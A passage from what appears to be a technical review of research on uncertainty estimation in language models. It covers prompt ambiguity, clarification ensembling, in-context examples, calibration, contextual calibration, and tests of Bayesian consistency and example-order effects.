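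For the model's own uncertainty, u(x), Lei and Cooper used two measures. One is the variance of repeated predictions at temperature 1. The other is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the predicted number. Their uncertainty alignment score is the Spearman correlation between u and v across the positions x₁ to xₘ:

A = ρ[(u(x₁), …, u(xₘ)), (v(x₁), …, v(xₘ))].

Spearman correlation compares only rank order. It is 1 if the model's uncertainty and the functions' disagreement have the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

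Suppose the one observed point is (0, 1) and the candidates are straight lines with slopes of −1, 0 and 1. At x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the variance of the three lines is 0, 0.67, 2.67 and 6. If the variance of the model's predictions at those positions is 0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the model has x = 1 and x = 2 in the wrong order, and the score is 0.8. Multiplying all the model's variances by a hundred would not change the score. A high score therefore shows that a model's variances are in the right order, but not that they are the right size.

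With a neutral prompt, alignment was often weak or negative. In the negative cases, the models tended to be more certain when the data left more uncertainty. The study's models ranged from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B to Qwen3.5-397B and GPT-5.4, though not every experiment included every model. All answered without reasoning first.

### Hints and warnings

A hint about the function's type should narrow the possibilities. Lei and Cooper kept the points fixed and varied the prompt's description of the function. Some prompts described its type as unknown, and some described it as nonlinear. Others named the correct type, with or without further details, or a wrong one. They then checked which family of functions best fitted the predictions and how far the predictions were from the true curve.

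Naming the correct type improved both results compared with stating that the type was unknown. Adding more correct details made the models recover the right family more often. Naming a wrong type made both results worse. The word "nonlinear" barely affected the predictions but sometimes changed the models' uncertainty.

A model can be misled by a wrong type without being inconsistent. When only a few points are available, several families may fit them, and a reasoner that trusts the prompt should follow the hint. The effect of correct details on uncertainty is harder to justify. GPT-4o and the Qwen models tended to become more confident as the prompt supplied more correct details, but GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B became less certain when the description included more complex formulas, perhaps because the formulas were harder for those models to use.

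In a second experiment, the prompt gave two points and named the function's family, either a bell curve or an S-shaped logistic curve. One version added a warning that many functions in that family could still fit the points. A control version added an irrelevant warning about colour, texture and smell in descriptions of food. Six models gave 50 predictions under each condition.

When the models predicted one point at a time, the relevant warning changed the distribution of predictions substantially, while the food warning changed it little. The relevant warning also improved alignment on both measures of uncertainty. Uncertainty rose where the candidate functions disagreed and fell where they agreed. This is better evidence than a general increase, because a model that merely followed an instruction to be less sure could have widened its predictions everywhere, which would have left its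 alignment score unchanged.

A consistent reasoner could have worked out everything in the warning from two points and the name of a family. The improvement therefore suggests that the models could take this information into account, but that the neutral prompt didn't lead them to do so. The size of the effect varied by model.

### One point at a time or all at once

Each prediction can come from a separate prompt, or one prompt can request the whole list. A consistent reasoner should assign the same probability to a given value at a given x either way. In the list format, however, the model reads its earlier predictions before making the next one.

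Lei and Cooper found that the list format weakened the warning's effect on both the predictions and alignment. It also produced more values that were impossible for any function of the stated family passing through the two observed points. An early error can spread through a list because later numbers must fit it. The comparison is imperfect because the list prompts also required a structured data format, while the single-point prompts required a bare number.

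The list format can also make the two measures of uncertainty disagree. Once the first few numbers are in place, the rest may be easy to predict, so token confidence is high within each list even if a second run gives a very different curve. The format also affects the uncertainty of combined quantities, such as averages. If the predictions at two positions each have a variance of 1, their average has a variance of 0.5 when they are independent and 1 when they always move together.

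Surprisingly, predictions from independent prompts formed smooth curves. For bell curves, the predictions rarely went much above 1, and the models often treated the two observed points as lying on opposite sides of the peak, although both could have been on the same side. The prompt did not supply these assumptions, and the models could not always describe them. In some trials, the predicted numbers formed a rising line, but when asked to name the trend, the model answered that it was unclear.

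### Confidence that dips and recovers

Lei and Cooper also revealed points one by one and recorded token confidence after each. They used 20 points per function and ran 300 sequences, covering six function families and five ways of choosing and ordering the points. Confidence typically fell at first and then recovered.

This pattern seems to conflict with a simple fact about the possible functions. Write H(D) for the set of functions that fit the data D. A function that fits all the points in a larger data set also fits those in any part of it, so

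if D ⊂ D′, then H(D′) ⊆ H(D).

Each new point can only rule functions out, so the largest gap between two possible functions at any x cannot grow. If confidence depended only on that gap, it would never fall. Lei and Cooper conclude that the dip in confidence comes from the model revising its beliefs.

That conclusion is sound, but a revision of this kind can be rational. Suppose a reasoner gives a straight line a probability of 90% and ten curves 1% each, which makes the entropy 0.80 bits. A new point then rules out only the line. Ten of the eleven functions remain, but they are now equally likely, so the entropy rises to 3.32 bits. The symptom that rightly made a reasoner less sure of a diagnosis had the same effect. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) similarly requires confidence to rise consistently as useful information arrives, which is reasonable as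 an average but too strict for every turn.

For comparison, Lei and Cooper gave the same sequences to a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for this kind of prediction, and its uncertainty shrank steadily. With fixed settings, a Gaussian process computes its uncertainty only from the points' x values, so a surprising y value can't increase it. The comparison therefore does not show that the language models were wrong to become less certain after a surprise.

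The effects of order are stronger evidence of inconsistency. Three of the five conditions used the same 20 points in different orders, and the models' final predictions could depend on the order even after they had been given all 20. Order also affected the timing of the dip, which came earlier when the most informative points were shown first and later when the least informative were. That effect is reasonable, since the models had been given different evidence at each step.

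In the other two conditions, an inserted false point contradicted the rest. Accuracy dropped abruptly and confidence became unstable. Recovery was weakest when the false point came near the end.

### Effects on optimisation

In Bayesian optimisation, a program picks what to try next by favouring options with a good predicted result or high uncertainty. Lei and Cooper used language models to make the predictions and token probabilities to estimate the uncertainty, with ten runs per condition. They measured regret, the gap between the best result found so far and the best possible one.

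In the first task, GPT-4o made predictions about Branin, a standard test function with two inputs. On the ordinary version, it had lower regret with one-point prompts than a Gaussian process did. The researchers then moved the best locations and started the search from points where the old and new functions had similar values. GPT-4o's advantage disappeared, which suggests that it had relied on familiarity with the original function. One-point prompts did better than lists, and warning the model that the data did not determine the function helped on the altered version.

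The second task used predictions from Qwen3.5-397B to tune the settings of a program that predicts house prices. One-point prompts improved fastest at the start but finished level with lists, with a mean regret of 0.0107 against 0.0108 for lists. SMAC3, a conventional optimiser, finished at 0.0043.

In the third task, GPT-5.4 helped choose the thickness and porosity of a battery electrode from 200 simulated designs. It found the best design in five of ten runs with a neutral prompt and eight with a warning, while SMAC3 found it in six. The warning described how porosity affects a battery at high and low discharge rates, so it supplied relevant facts and is not comparable with the earlier warning about ambiguity.

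These experiments show that the prompt affects which options get tried. The prompts also changed the predictions, so the experiments don't establish that better uncertainty estimates caused the improvement.

### "Think of a food"

Some requests are open because the user wants the model to choose. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, wrote eight of these, including "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and similar ones for a sport, a philosopher and an invention. They sampled 50 completions of each at temperature 1 from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B. On all eight prompts, the instruction-tuned model's completions covered fewer topics, and a larger share of them were about the most common topic.

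Asvin G. and Lindsey call this low "semantic entropy", meaning a narrow spread of topics. They argue that the instruction-tuned model settles on a topic before it produces the first token. Repetition alone doesn't prove that, but they also ran interventions. In the first, they began the model's reply for it with text on a particular topic, such as "Haggis is". The instruction-tuned model was less certain about the rest of the reply when the user had asked for any food than when the user had asked about haggis. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the opening words narrowed down an open-ended request.

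They then asked the instruction-tuned model whether someone else had written the start of its reply. In cases where it correctly detected the inserted text, they replaced the internal values stored while it read the open request with those from the matching specific request. The probability that it reported an insertion fell below 0.01 in four of the five topic areas and to 0.16 in the other. The model evidently stores something about its intended topic while reading the prompt.

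No food is the correct answer here, so low entropy reflects the model's tendency to repeat an answer. If a model picks pizza in 45 of 50 completions, the 90% measures how strongly it favors pizza, not its chance of being right. A model that names twenty foods equally often may have learned just as much about food. The base model's wider spread doesn't measure knowledge either, but it may be closer to the variety of answers that different people would write.

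The same tendency could affect answers to factual questions. If instruction tuning teaches a model to settle on one of several acceptable answers, its entropy will be low even when the prompt gives no reason to prefer that answer. The size of this effect in current models is uncertain, since the topic test used one model from 2024 and very simple prompts.

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, warn against treating lower entropy as simply a loss of variety. They also found that fine-tuning generally reduces uncertainty, but argue that earlier comparisons ignored output length. In base models, longer outputs often became more predictable per token. After fine-tuning, longer outputs tended to remain informative, and entropy per token was a much better guide to differences in meaning. Their analysis concerns variety across whole outputs,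 so it is compatible with a model that keeps choosing the same food but writes about it in different ways.

### Underspecified programming tasks

In programming, one can run a model's code to check whether the model detected that the task left a choice open. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on tasks rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They sampled programs at temperature 0.8 and grouped those that gave the same outputs on a set of test inputs.

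On average, the programs disagreed more when the description was underspecified. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, measured inconsistency was 2.79 times as high as with the original descriptions. But on the rewritten versions of MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, all ten programs behaved identically in 50% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of rewriting. In those cases, comparing the programs would not have revealed a problem with the description.

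In 23% to 55% of the rewritten tasks, every sampled program behaved the same way and failed the tests, compared with roughly 10% of the original tasks. For example, in the original task about the maximum of a mixed list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, but the tests required the largest integer. It seems harsh to call the program wrong when the description allowed either choice. The serious problem is that a user who sees ten matching programs has no hint that there was a choice.

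Even if all ten samples agree, other interpretations could have a combined probability of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Richter and Papadakis estimate that lowering this limit to below 1% takes about 300 samples per task, which would cost $391 for 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten samples per task.

Some systems ask the user a question only when sampled programs disagree. Richter and Papadakis simulated this with GPT-4.1-mini and a second model acting as the user. On the ambiguous tasks, the pass rate rose from 36% to 51%, well below the 76% for the original descriptions. In 23% of these tasks, the system returned a wrong program without asking a question because its samples all agreed.

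### Generating the clarifications

Input clarification ensembling avoids this blind spot by supplying different readings of the prompt deliberately. This is the method by which Hou and colleagues add clarifications to a question, and it works as follows:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question, each settling it in a different way.
2. The model under test answers the question with each clarification attached. In the original experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave ten answers at temperature 0.5.
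3. A language model groups the answers by meaning, and the earlier formula splits the total entropy into between-prompt and within-prompt parts, with the clarifications as the prompt versions.

A large between-prompt part of the uncertainty indicates ambiguity, and Hou and colleagues attribute the within-prompt part to lack of knowledge. For example, a model that always answers "Tbilisi" when asked for the capital of Georgia has zero entropy on the original question. If "the US state" is added to the question, the model may answer "Atlanta", and the method can then detect the ambiguity.

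The test used 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people have marked the questions that have several readings. It measured whether the scores ranked these ambiguous questions above clear ones.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of the original question | 0.55 |
| Asking the model whether the question is ambiguous | 0.55 |
| Clarifications from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 0.67 |
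| Clarifications from GPT-4 | 0.72 |
| Clarifications written by people | 0.90 |

Most of the difficulty is evidently in finding the possible readings. AmbigQA notes that many of the ambiguities in its questions become apparent only after looking at one or more Wikipedia pages. On a second set, with instructions written to be openly ambiguous, AUROC reached 0.81 with generated clarifications and 0.97 with the reference ones.

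Attributing the within-prompt part to lack of knowledge is wrong when the outcome is random. For a fair coin, 50% each for heads and tails is the correct prediction, but Hou and colleagues' method would classify the full bit of uncertainty as missing knowledge. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* that this interpretation is correct only if the answer is certain once the user's meaning is clear.

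They propose three parts instead, using several models as well as several clarifications. Let p(z,m) be the answer distribution of model m under clarification z, p(m) its average over clarifications, and p̄ the average over both. Then

H(p̄) = mean H[p(z,m)] + mean D[p(z,m), p(m)] + mean D[p(m), p̄],

where D[p, q] = Σ p log₂(p/q), the same distance as in the between-prompt formula. The first term is the uncertainty that remains after clarification. The second is the expected benefit of clarifying, and the third is disagreement between models. If there is only one model, the third term is zero and the formula reduces to Hou and colleagues' version. That zero doesn't mean the model lacks no knowledge, only that a single model provides no disagreement to measure.

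Vashurin and colleagues tested this on ambiguous questions, using 1,971 questions from AmbigQA, and on missing evidence, using 1,000 pairs of passages. Each pair had an original passage and a copy without the key text. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote five clarifications for each input, and three groups of small open models gave the answers. The table shows the range of AUROC across the groups.

| Score | Finding passages with missing text | Finding ambiguous questions |
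|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit of clarifying | 0.77–0.79 | 0.60–0.67 |
| Total uncertainty without clarifications | 0.73–0.78 | 0.49–0.50 |

Ordinary uncertainty detected missing evidence almost as well as the new score but did no better than chance on ambiguous questions. Part of this contrast may come from the data, since the passages came in matched pairs and the AmbigQA questions did not. Total uncertainty without clarifications detected wrong answers to clear questions with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.84, higher than any of the three parts. Clarifications therefore seem most useful for deciding whether to ask the user a question.

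Ambiguity also makes it harder to predict errors. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that existing uncertainty scores did well on questions with one answer but performed close to randomly on ambiguous questions. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combined uncertainty scores with a separate signal of whether the question was ambiguous. This improved error prediction for every model, score and dataset tested, but training the predictor required questions already labelled for ambiguity.

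## Examples in the prompt

Solved examples can also clarify an ambiguous prompt. Given only "Input: Amazing. Sentiment:", a model might write "Positive", "good" or a number of stars. Adding one example labelled "Negative" and another labelled "Positive" shows the model what the task is and which words to use. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model adapts to the task without any change to its parameters.

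When adding examples lowers entropy, the model may have learned something about the task, or it may only have settled on a format or be copying the last label it read. None of the experiments below includes a model released after 2024, so it is unclear how far the results apply to current models.

### From no examples to eight

*A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA-30B, a base model, on eight datasets with up to eight examples in the prompt. Adding the first example raised accuracy on all eight datasets but also raised calibration error on six. The table shows four of the datasets: SST-2 (positive or negative film reviews), CB (whether one statement follows from another), AGNews (news topics) and CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning, with worked reasoning in the examples).

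| Dataset | Accuracy with 0, 1 and 8 examples | ECE with 0, 1 and 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61%, 93%, 96% | 0.083, 0.163, 0.080 |
| CB | 50%, 70%, 80% | 0.069, 0.312, 0.181 |
| AGNews | 37%, 83%, 86% | 0.261, 0.043, 0.047 |
| CommonsenseQA | 36%, 59%, 65% | 0.048, 0.232, 0.289 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that as examples are added, calibration tends to get worse at first and then better. This is true of SST-2 but not CommonsenseQA. Of the seven datasets with results for eight examples, only three had clearly lower error with eight than with one.

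A higher calibration error can come from underconfidence as well as overconfidence. With one example in the prompt, the model was right on 93% of the SST-2 reviews, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 0.07. The ECE was 0.163, so at least part of the error must come from underconfidence.

A correction fitted on prompts with one number of examples may not work for prompts with a different number. The researchers fitted a temperature to LLaMA-2-7B's answers to prompts without examples, then applied it to prompts with one to eight examples. This lowered the ECE on SST-2 for most numbers of examples, but raised it on AGNews for all of them.

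### From four examples to 240

*Uncertainty Unveiled* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer lists of examples on three base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Qwen1.5-7B. The easy tasks were AGNews, SST-2 and CommonsenseQA, with up to 128 examples. The hard tasks, with up to 240 examples, were logic puzzles in which the model has to work out the order of three, five or seven objects from a few clues.

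The measurement has three steps:

1. For each question, draw six sets of examples at random.
2. For each set, generate ten candidate outputs with beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations instead of drawing at random. Combine their probabilities into one distribution over the answer labels.
3. Average the six distributions and compute the entropy of the result, which is the total uncertainty.

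On the easy tasks, the first few examples cut the total sharply and later ones made little difference. On the hard tasks, the first examples had little effect, and Wang and colleagues write that substantial gains came only after several hundred, although their longest prompts had 240. The results for individual questions suggest a more gradual change. On the seven-object puzzles, the share of questions on which Llama's entropy was lower than with four examples rose from 48% at 20 examples to 59% at 80, 75% at 120 and 83% at 240.

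The next table compares the longest prompts with four-example prompts. Each cell gives the share of questions on which entropy fell, then the share on which it rose. On the remaining questions, entropy changed too little to count.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 91%, 9% | 79%, 16% | 84%, 13% |
| SST-2 | 92%, 6% | 90%, 9% | 72%, 2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 81%, 17% | 36%, 24% | 15%, 73% |
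| Three objects | 62%, 35% | 82%, 10% | 36%, 61% |
| Five objects | 84%, 13% | 79%, 15% | 69%, 15% |
| Seven objects | 83%, 15% | 97%, 1% | 53%, 45% |

Qwen1.5-7B is a clear exception to the general trend, since more examples made it less certain on most of the CommonsenseQA questions and three-object puzzles. Mistral-7B became more certain on nearly all the seven-object puzzles, as measured by lower entropy, but its reported accuracy did not change.

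Adding examples sometimes made entropy a better predictor of errors. For Llama on AGNews, AUROC rose from 0.69 with one example to 0.84 with 128, but on SST-2 it barely changed. AUROC does not measure overconfidence, so these figures do not show whether the longer prompts improved calibration.

### Which part of the uncertainty falls

Wang and colleagues attribute the lower entropy mainly to a fall in "epistemic" uncertainty, meaning that the examples supply knowledge the model lacked. They take their method from *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, and use "epistemic" for the average entropy within one set of examples (the within-prompt part) and "aleatoric" for the between-prompt part. Without those labels, their conclusion is that longer lists made the models more certain under any given set of examples, which accounted for most of the fall in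 total entropy.

This conclusion does not hold for all of their own results. They repeated the test on two larger instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B.

| Model and task | Examples | Within-prompt | Between-prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, five objects | 1 to 240 | 0.229 to 0.124 | 0.116 to 0.121 | 62% to 73% |
| 14B, AGNews | 2 to 256 | 0.057 to 0.026 | 0.091 to 0.039 | 88% to 91% |
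| 32B, five objects | 1 to 120 | 0.121 to 0.082 | 0.232 to 0.120 | 75% to 84% |
| 32B, AGNews | 2 to 128 | 0.151 to 0.018 | 0.069 to 0.030 | 89% to 93% |

The within-prompt part accounts for most of the fall in the first and last rows. In the two middle rows, most of the fall is in the between-prompt part, which means the choice of examples mattered less as the lists grew.

Within-prompt entropy doesn't directly measure missing knowledge, because it should stay high for random outcomes such as coin flips, no matter how many examples the model has seen. The logic puzzles each have one right answer, so lower entropy is a sensible goal for them.

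Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest reducing the between-prompt part by choosing the examples that lower the entropy most for each question. This rule could favour examples that make the model confidently wrong, as the lowest-entropy rule sometimes did with retrieved passages.

Jayasekera and colleagues estimate missing knowledge by testing how much one more example could help:

1. Compute the entropy of the model's answer to the question, given the existing examples.
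2. Make up another input, have the model answer it, and add the pair to the examples. Average the new entropy of the original answer over the possible answers to the made-up input.
3. Try several such inputs. The largest fall in entropy is an estimate of the part that more data could remove. For a consistent reasoner, this estimate can only be too low.

The method discards any made-up input that shifts the model's average prediction by more than a small amount, because a consistent reasoner learns nothing on average from its own guesses. In a simple task with two overlapping classes, the part of Qwen2.5-14B's uncertainty that more data could remove fell as the number of examples grew, and fell fastest for inputs similar to the examples. The remaining uncertainty was highest at the boundary between the classes, where the labels are random.

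The method is less reliable on real text. The researchers gave the model examples from one question-answering dataset and tried to detect questions from another. Using only the removable part of the entropy instead of the total raised AUROC in four of six dataset pairings and lowered it in two. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) uses the model's internal representations to estimate the part of the uncertainty due to ambiguous data.

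### Different examples and repeated ones

A list of 128 examples contains more information than a list of four, but it is also longer. To separate the effects of information and length, Wang and colleagues filled long prompts for Llama-3.1-8B with copies of the same four or ten examples. On both AGNews and the five-object puzzles, only distinct examples were effective at reducing within-prompt entropy.

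This is good evidence that length alone did not cause the fall. It also suggests that the model did not treat the copies as new evidence, since doing so should increase certainty. For example, suppose a list has three positive labels and one negative, and every underlying rate of positive labels was equally plausible at the start. The predicted chance of another positive label is then 4/6, or 67%. Counting ten copies of the list as 40 separate cases would raise it to 31/42, or 74%.

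Repeating an example can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B classified 74% of SST-2 reviews correctly with one example and 95% with eight different ones. Two ways of repeating a single example up to eight times gave 82% and 61%. Calibration error was 0.064 with the eight different examples, compared with 0.111 and 0.219 with the repeated ones.

Wang and colleagues also tried to explain the lower entropy by examining the models' logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each possible token and then turns into probabilities. They report that more examples raised the correct option's score and widened its lead over the others. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so only the gaps between scores matter. But a wider lead can't fully explain the lower entropy, because on CommonsenseQA the average gap they list for Llama shrank from 2.86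 with four examples to 2.53 with 128, although entropy fell on most questions.

### The labels on the examples

Examples also show how often each answer occurs. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, was biased towards the labels that appeared most often in the prompt's examples. On a fact-completion task, a 2.7-billion-parameter version repeated one of the four example answers 50% of the time, although one of them was correct for only 25% of the questions.

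This response to labels may be partly reasonable. If a prompt contains four example reviews, three of them positive, and no explanation of how they were chosen, a consistent reasoner should consider the next review somewhat more likely to be positive than negative. But the text of that review should usually count for more than the four labels.

Treating a label's position as evidence is harder to justify. GPT-3 also favoured labels near the end of the prompt, which Zhao and colleagues call recency bias. When the first three examples were positive and the fourth was negative, the model classified nearly 90% of the test reviews as negative. It also favoured labels that are common words. On a dataset with 14 equally sized classes, it predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

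These biases often shifted all of the model's probabilities in the same direction. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave most reviews a high probability of being positive, so the usual 50% threshold misclassified many negative reviews as positive. Raising the threshold to 68% gave 94% accuracy with the same probabilities.

### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues estimate the shift by replacing the question with text that has no content, such as "N/A". With two sentiment examples in the prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. The correction, called contextual calibration, works as follows:

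1. Keep the examples, their order and the format exactly as they are, but put "N/A" in place of the question.
2. Record the probability of each label, p(k | N/A), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.
3. For a real question x, divide each label's probability by the recorded one and choose the label with the largest result. To get probabilities, rescale again:

q(k | x) = [p(k | x) / p(k | N/A)] / Σⱼ [p(j | x) / p(j | N/A)].

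Suppose a model gives a review a 60% probability of being positive and a 40% probability of being negative. Dividing gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative. After rescaling, the probability of positive is 48%, so the predicted label changes to negative.

The researchers averaged the model's predictions over three inputs with no content, one of them an empty string. The correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on AGNews from 44% to 74% when the prompt had no examples. It also usually reduced how much accuracy varied between sets of examples. The method requires only a few extra queries for each prompt, and no labelled data beyond the examples.

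Zhao and colleagues compare contextual calibration to zeroing a weighing scale and distinguish it from calibration in the field's usual sense, which means matching confidence to accuracy. The method assumes that every label should be equally likely when the question has no content, such as "N/A". That suits SST-2, which has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. But if 90% of a shop's reviews are positive, a reasoner who knows this should give "N/A" a 90% chance of being positive, and the correction would discard that knowledge.

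### The order of the examples

Reordering the examples can change accuracy as much as replacing them. The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4% depending on the order of the same four sentiment examples. In another test, Zhao and colleagues reversed the order of a pair of examples and accuracy fell from 88.5% to 51.3%. Adding examples did not reliably help, and accuracy could still vary widely with 16 examples.

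Reviews from separate films are interchangeable, so their order should not affect a consistent reasoner's prediction. These models do react to order, so they are not exact Bayesian reasoners on this task. Researchers have since asked how far the models depart from Bayesian reasoning and whether this makes their predictions much worse.

### Testing a model on its own continuations

Falck and colleagues tested the martingale property, which requires that a model's predictions do not drift on average as it extends a list of interchangeable items. They gave each model some data, had it generate further items, and compared the results with a Bayesian reasoner that knew the form of the data. There were three experiments:

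- **Coin flips:** the chance of heads was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and the prompt stated that it was fixed but unknown.
- **Numbers from a bell curve:** the mean was −1, 0 or 1, and the prompt gave the variance as 1 but not the mean.
- **Diagnoses:** each record listed whether a patient had a fever and whether they had an invented disease. The disease occurred in 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of the others.

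The researchers tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though they ran GPT-4 in only some of the tests. In the coin tests, they usually generated 200 continuations for each setting, each either half or twice as long as the observed data.

They summarised the continuations with three statistics. Write zᵢ for the i-th generated item, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. For a continuation of m items,

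T₁ = average of (mean of z₁ to zₘ⸝₂ − mean of the remaining items),

with the average running over all continuations. If the first half averages 48% heads and the second half 55%, T₁ is −0.07. For a Bayesian reasoner it should be zero, apart from sampling noise. For the bell curve, the researchers also used the squares of the items, which can reveal a change in spread.

The second statistic checks whether an item has a special connection with the one immediately after it:

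T₂ = average of (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₊ₖ) zᵢ.

For coins, this compares how often heads comes right after heads with how often it comes k flips after heads. The order of the flips has no meaning, so the two rates should be equal on average.

The third statistic, T₃, measures the model's uncertainty about the coin's bias. The researchers computed the share of heads in each continuation, and T₃ is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of these shares. A model that is uncertain about the bias should produce some continuations with many heads and others with few.

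On short coin continuations, T₁ and T₂ were mostly within the range expected from a Bayesian reasoner, though GPT-4 was the main exception. They fell outside that range more often when the continuation was twice as long as the data. When it was ten times as long, Llama 2 and Mistral drifted steadily towards heads, although they had received no new evidence.

On the bell curve with a mean of −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5's numbers varied too little, with a variance of 0.71. A reasoner that is unsure of the mean should generate numbers with a variance above 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the known spread. GPT-3.5 therefore can't have been using Bayes' rule with the form of data the prompt described. In the diagnosis experiment, results from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell outside the Bayesian range.

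These failures show that the tested models are not exact Bayesian predictors of interchangeable data. The models could still approximate such predictors well over a few steps, as the short coin continuations roughly showed. The tests also don't measure the effect of reordering a prompt's examples, because the researchers shuffled the observed data afresh for each continuation.

### How fast uncertainty should shrink

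A reasoner becomes more certain of a coin's bias as it sees more flips. The spread of its estimate is roughly proportional to 1/√n after n flips, so four times as much data halves the spread. Falck and colleagues used T₃ to test this. They used a fair coin and continuations half as long as the data, because all the models they compared had roughly passed the earlier tests in that setting.

For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the spread shrank more slowly than it should have. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had little data. The largest GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the right rate but didn't match it exactly. When the spread shrinks too slowly, either the model is learning inefficiently from the examples or the spread doesn't accurately reflect how much it has learned.

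This test is stricter than checking whether uncertainty falls as examples accumulate. GPT-3.5's uncertainty fell, but it started too low and declined too slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the instruction-tuned models in the study, generally did worst, which fits the finding that such tuning harms calibration. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on similar sequences helped, but the tuned model still failed some tests.

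### What order costs in prediction loss

Chlon and colleagues judge order effects by the log loss they add, and they separate this cost from the model's other errors. Write b for the Bayesian prediction, q_g for the model's prediction when the examples come in order g, and q̄ for the average of q_g over orders. With D as the distance used in earlier sections, the extra log loss splits into two parts:

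mean of D[b, q_g] = D[b, q̄] + J.

The left side is the average extra loss from using a single order. D[b, q̄] is the part that would remain after averaging the predictions, and J is the part due to relying on one arbitrary order. J is never negative. If b gives every answer some probability, J is zero only when all orders give the same prediction.

Suppose the Bayesian prediction for heads is 0.7, and the model predicts 0.9 with one order of the examples and 0.7 with another. The extra losses are 0.222 and 0 bits, which average 0.111. Averaging the two predictions gives 0.8, which has an extra loss of 0.041 bits. The other 0.070 bits arise because the model's prediction changes with the order of the examples.

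The main experiments used two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 256 observations, either coin flips or draws from four symbols.

| Task and model | Extra loss with one order, in bits | Distance after averaging orders, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Coin, 7B | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Coin, 14B | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Four symbols, 7B | 0.039 | 0.005 |
| Four symbols, 14B | 0.022 | 0.005 |

The figures of 0.011 to 0.039 bits per prediction are the total extra loss, including loss that order doesn't cause. The last column suggests that order accounts for most of the total, although subtracting the columns gives only a rough estimate. Chlon and colleagues computed the last column with the two distributions in D swapped.

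A predictor that counts frequencies would also come close to the Bayesian prediction after 256 observations, but the two differ more with less data. After four draws from four symbols, at least one symbol has usually not appeared, and counting gives it a probability of zero. Qwen2.5-7B's averaged prediction gave unseen symbols some probability and was 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the counting one. This is evidence that the model does more than copy frequencies from the prompt.

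The researchers also trained small networks from scratch on coin flips to find out where the sensitivity to order comes from. Language models usually receive a positional encoding, a signal that marks each token's place in the text. Without one, the small networks gave the same prediction whatever the order of the flips, but their predictions varied slightly with order when they had any of four common encodings. By design, these networks could not detect order without an encoding, whereas GPT-3 processes text from left to right, which may convey order by itself.

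These results show that a model that isn't exactly Bayesian need not be much worse at prediction, at least for simple tasks with many observations. They don't contradict the drift that Falck and colleagues found. Chlon and colleagues scored one prediction at a time on real data, while a model that continues a list treats its own output as data, so small errors can build up. An extra loss of 0.020 bits per flip, if it stayed constant, would add up to 2 bits over 100 flips.

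### Averaging over orders

When order has no meaning, one remedy is to ask the question several times with the examples shuffled and average the answer probabilities. With L random orders,

p̄(a) = (1/L) Σₗ p(a | x, order l).

Jayasekera and colleagues use this average as the model's prediction before splitting its uncertainty into parts. The averaged prediction's log loss is never higher than the average log loss of the predictions from the separate orders.

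The benefit of averaging over example orders varies a lot between tasks. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B eight examples before each of 1,200 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, and averaged its predictions over 16 orders of the examples. Log loss fell only from 0.7235 to 0.7212, and accuracy hardly changed. Of the 359 questions that the averaged prediction got wrong, 319 were wrong under every order, so averaging had little to correct.

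On a multiple-choice version of school mathematics problems, averaging over eight orders lowered log loss from 1.542 to 1.495 and ECE from 0.320 to 0.310, while accuracy stayed near 43%. The researchers also shuffled retrieved passages while roughly preserving the search ranking. Averaging over these orders saved 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.014 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Averaging over orders changes the uncertainty score as well as the prediction. The averaged distribution includes the spread between orders, so its entropy can't be lower than the average entropy of the individual orders. A threshold set with a single order may therefore flag more answers after averaging. The higher entropy should often help an overconfident model, but it could worsen calibration for an underconfident one, as LLaMA-30B seems to have been on some film reviews.

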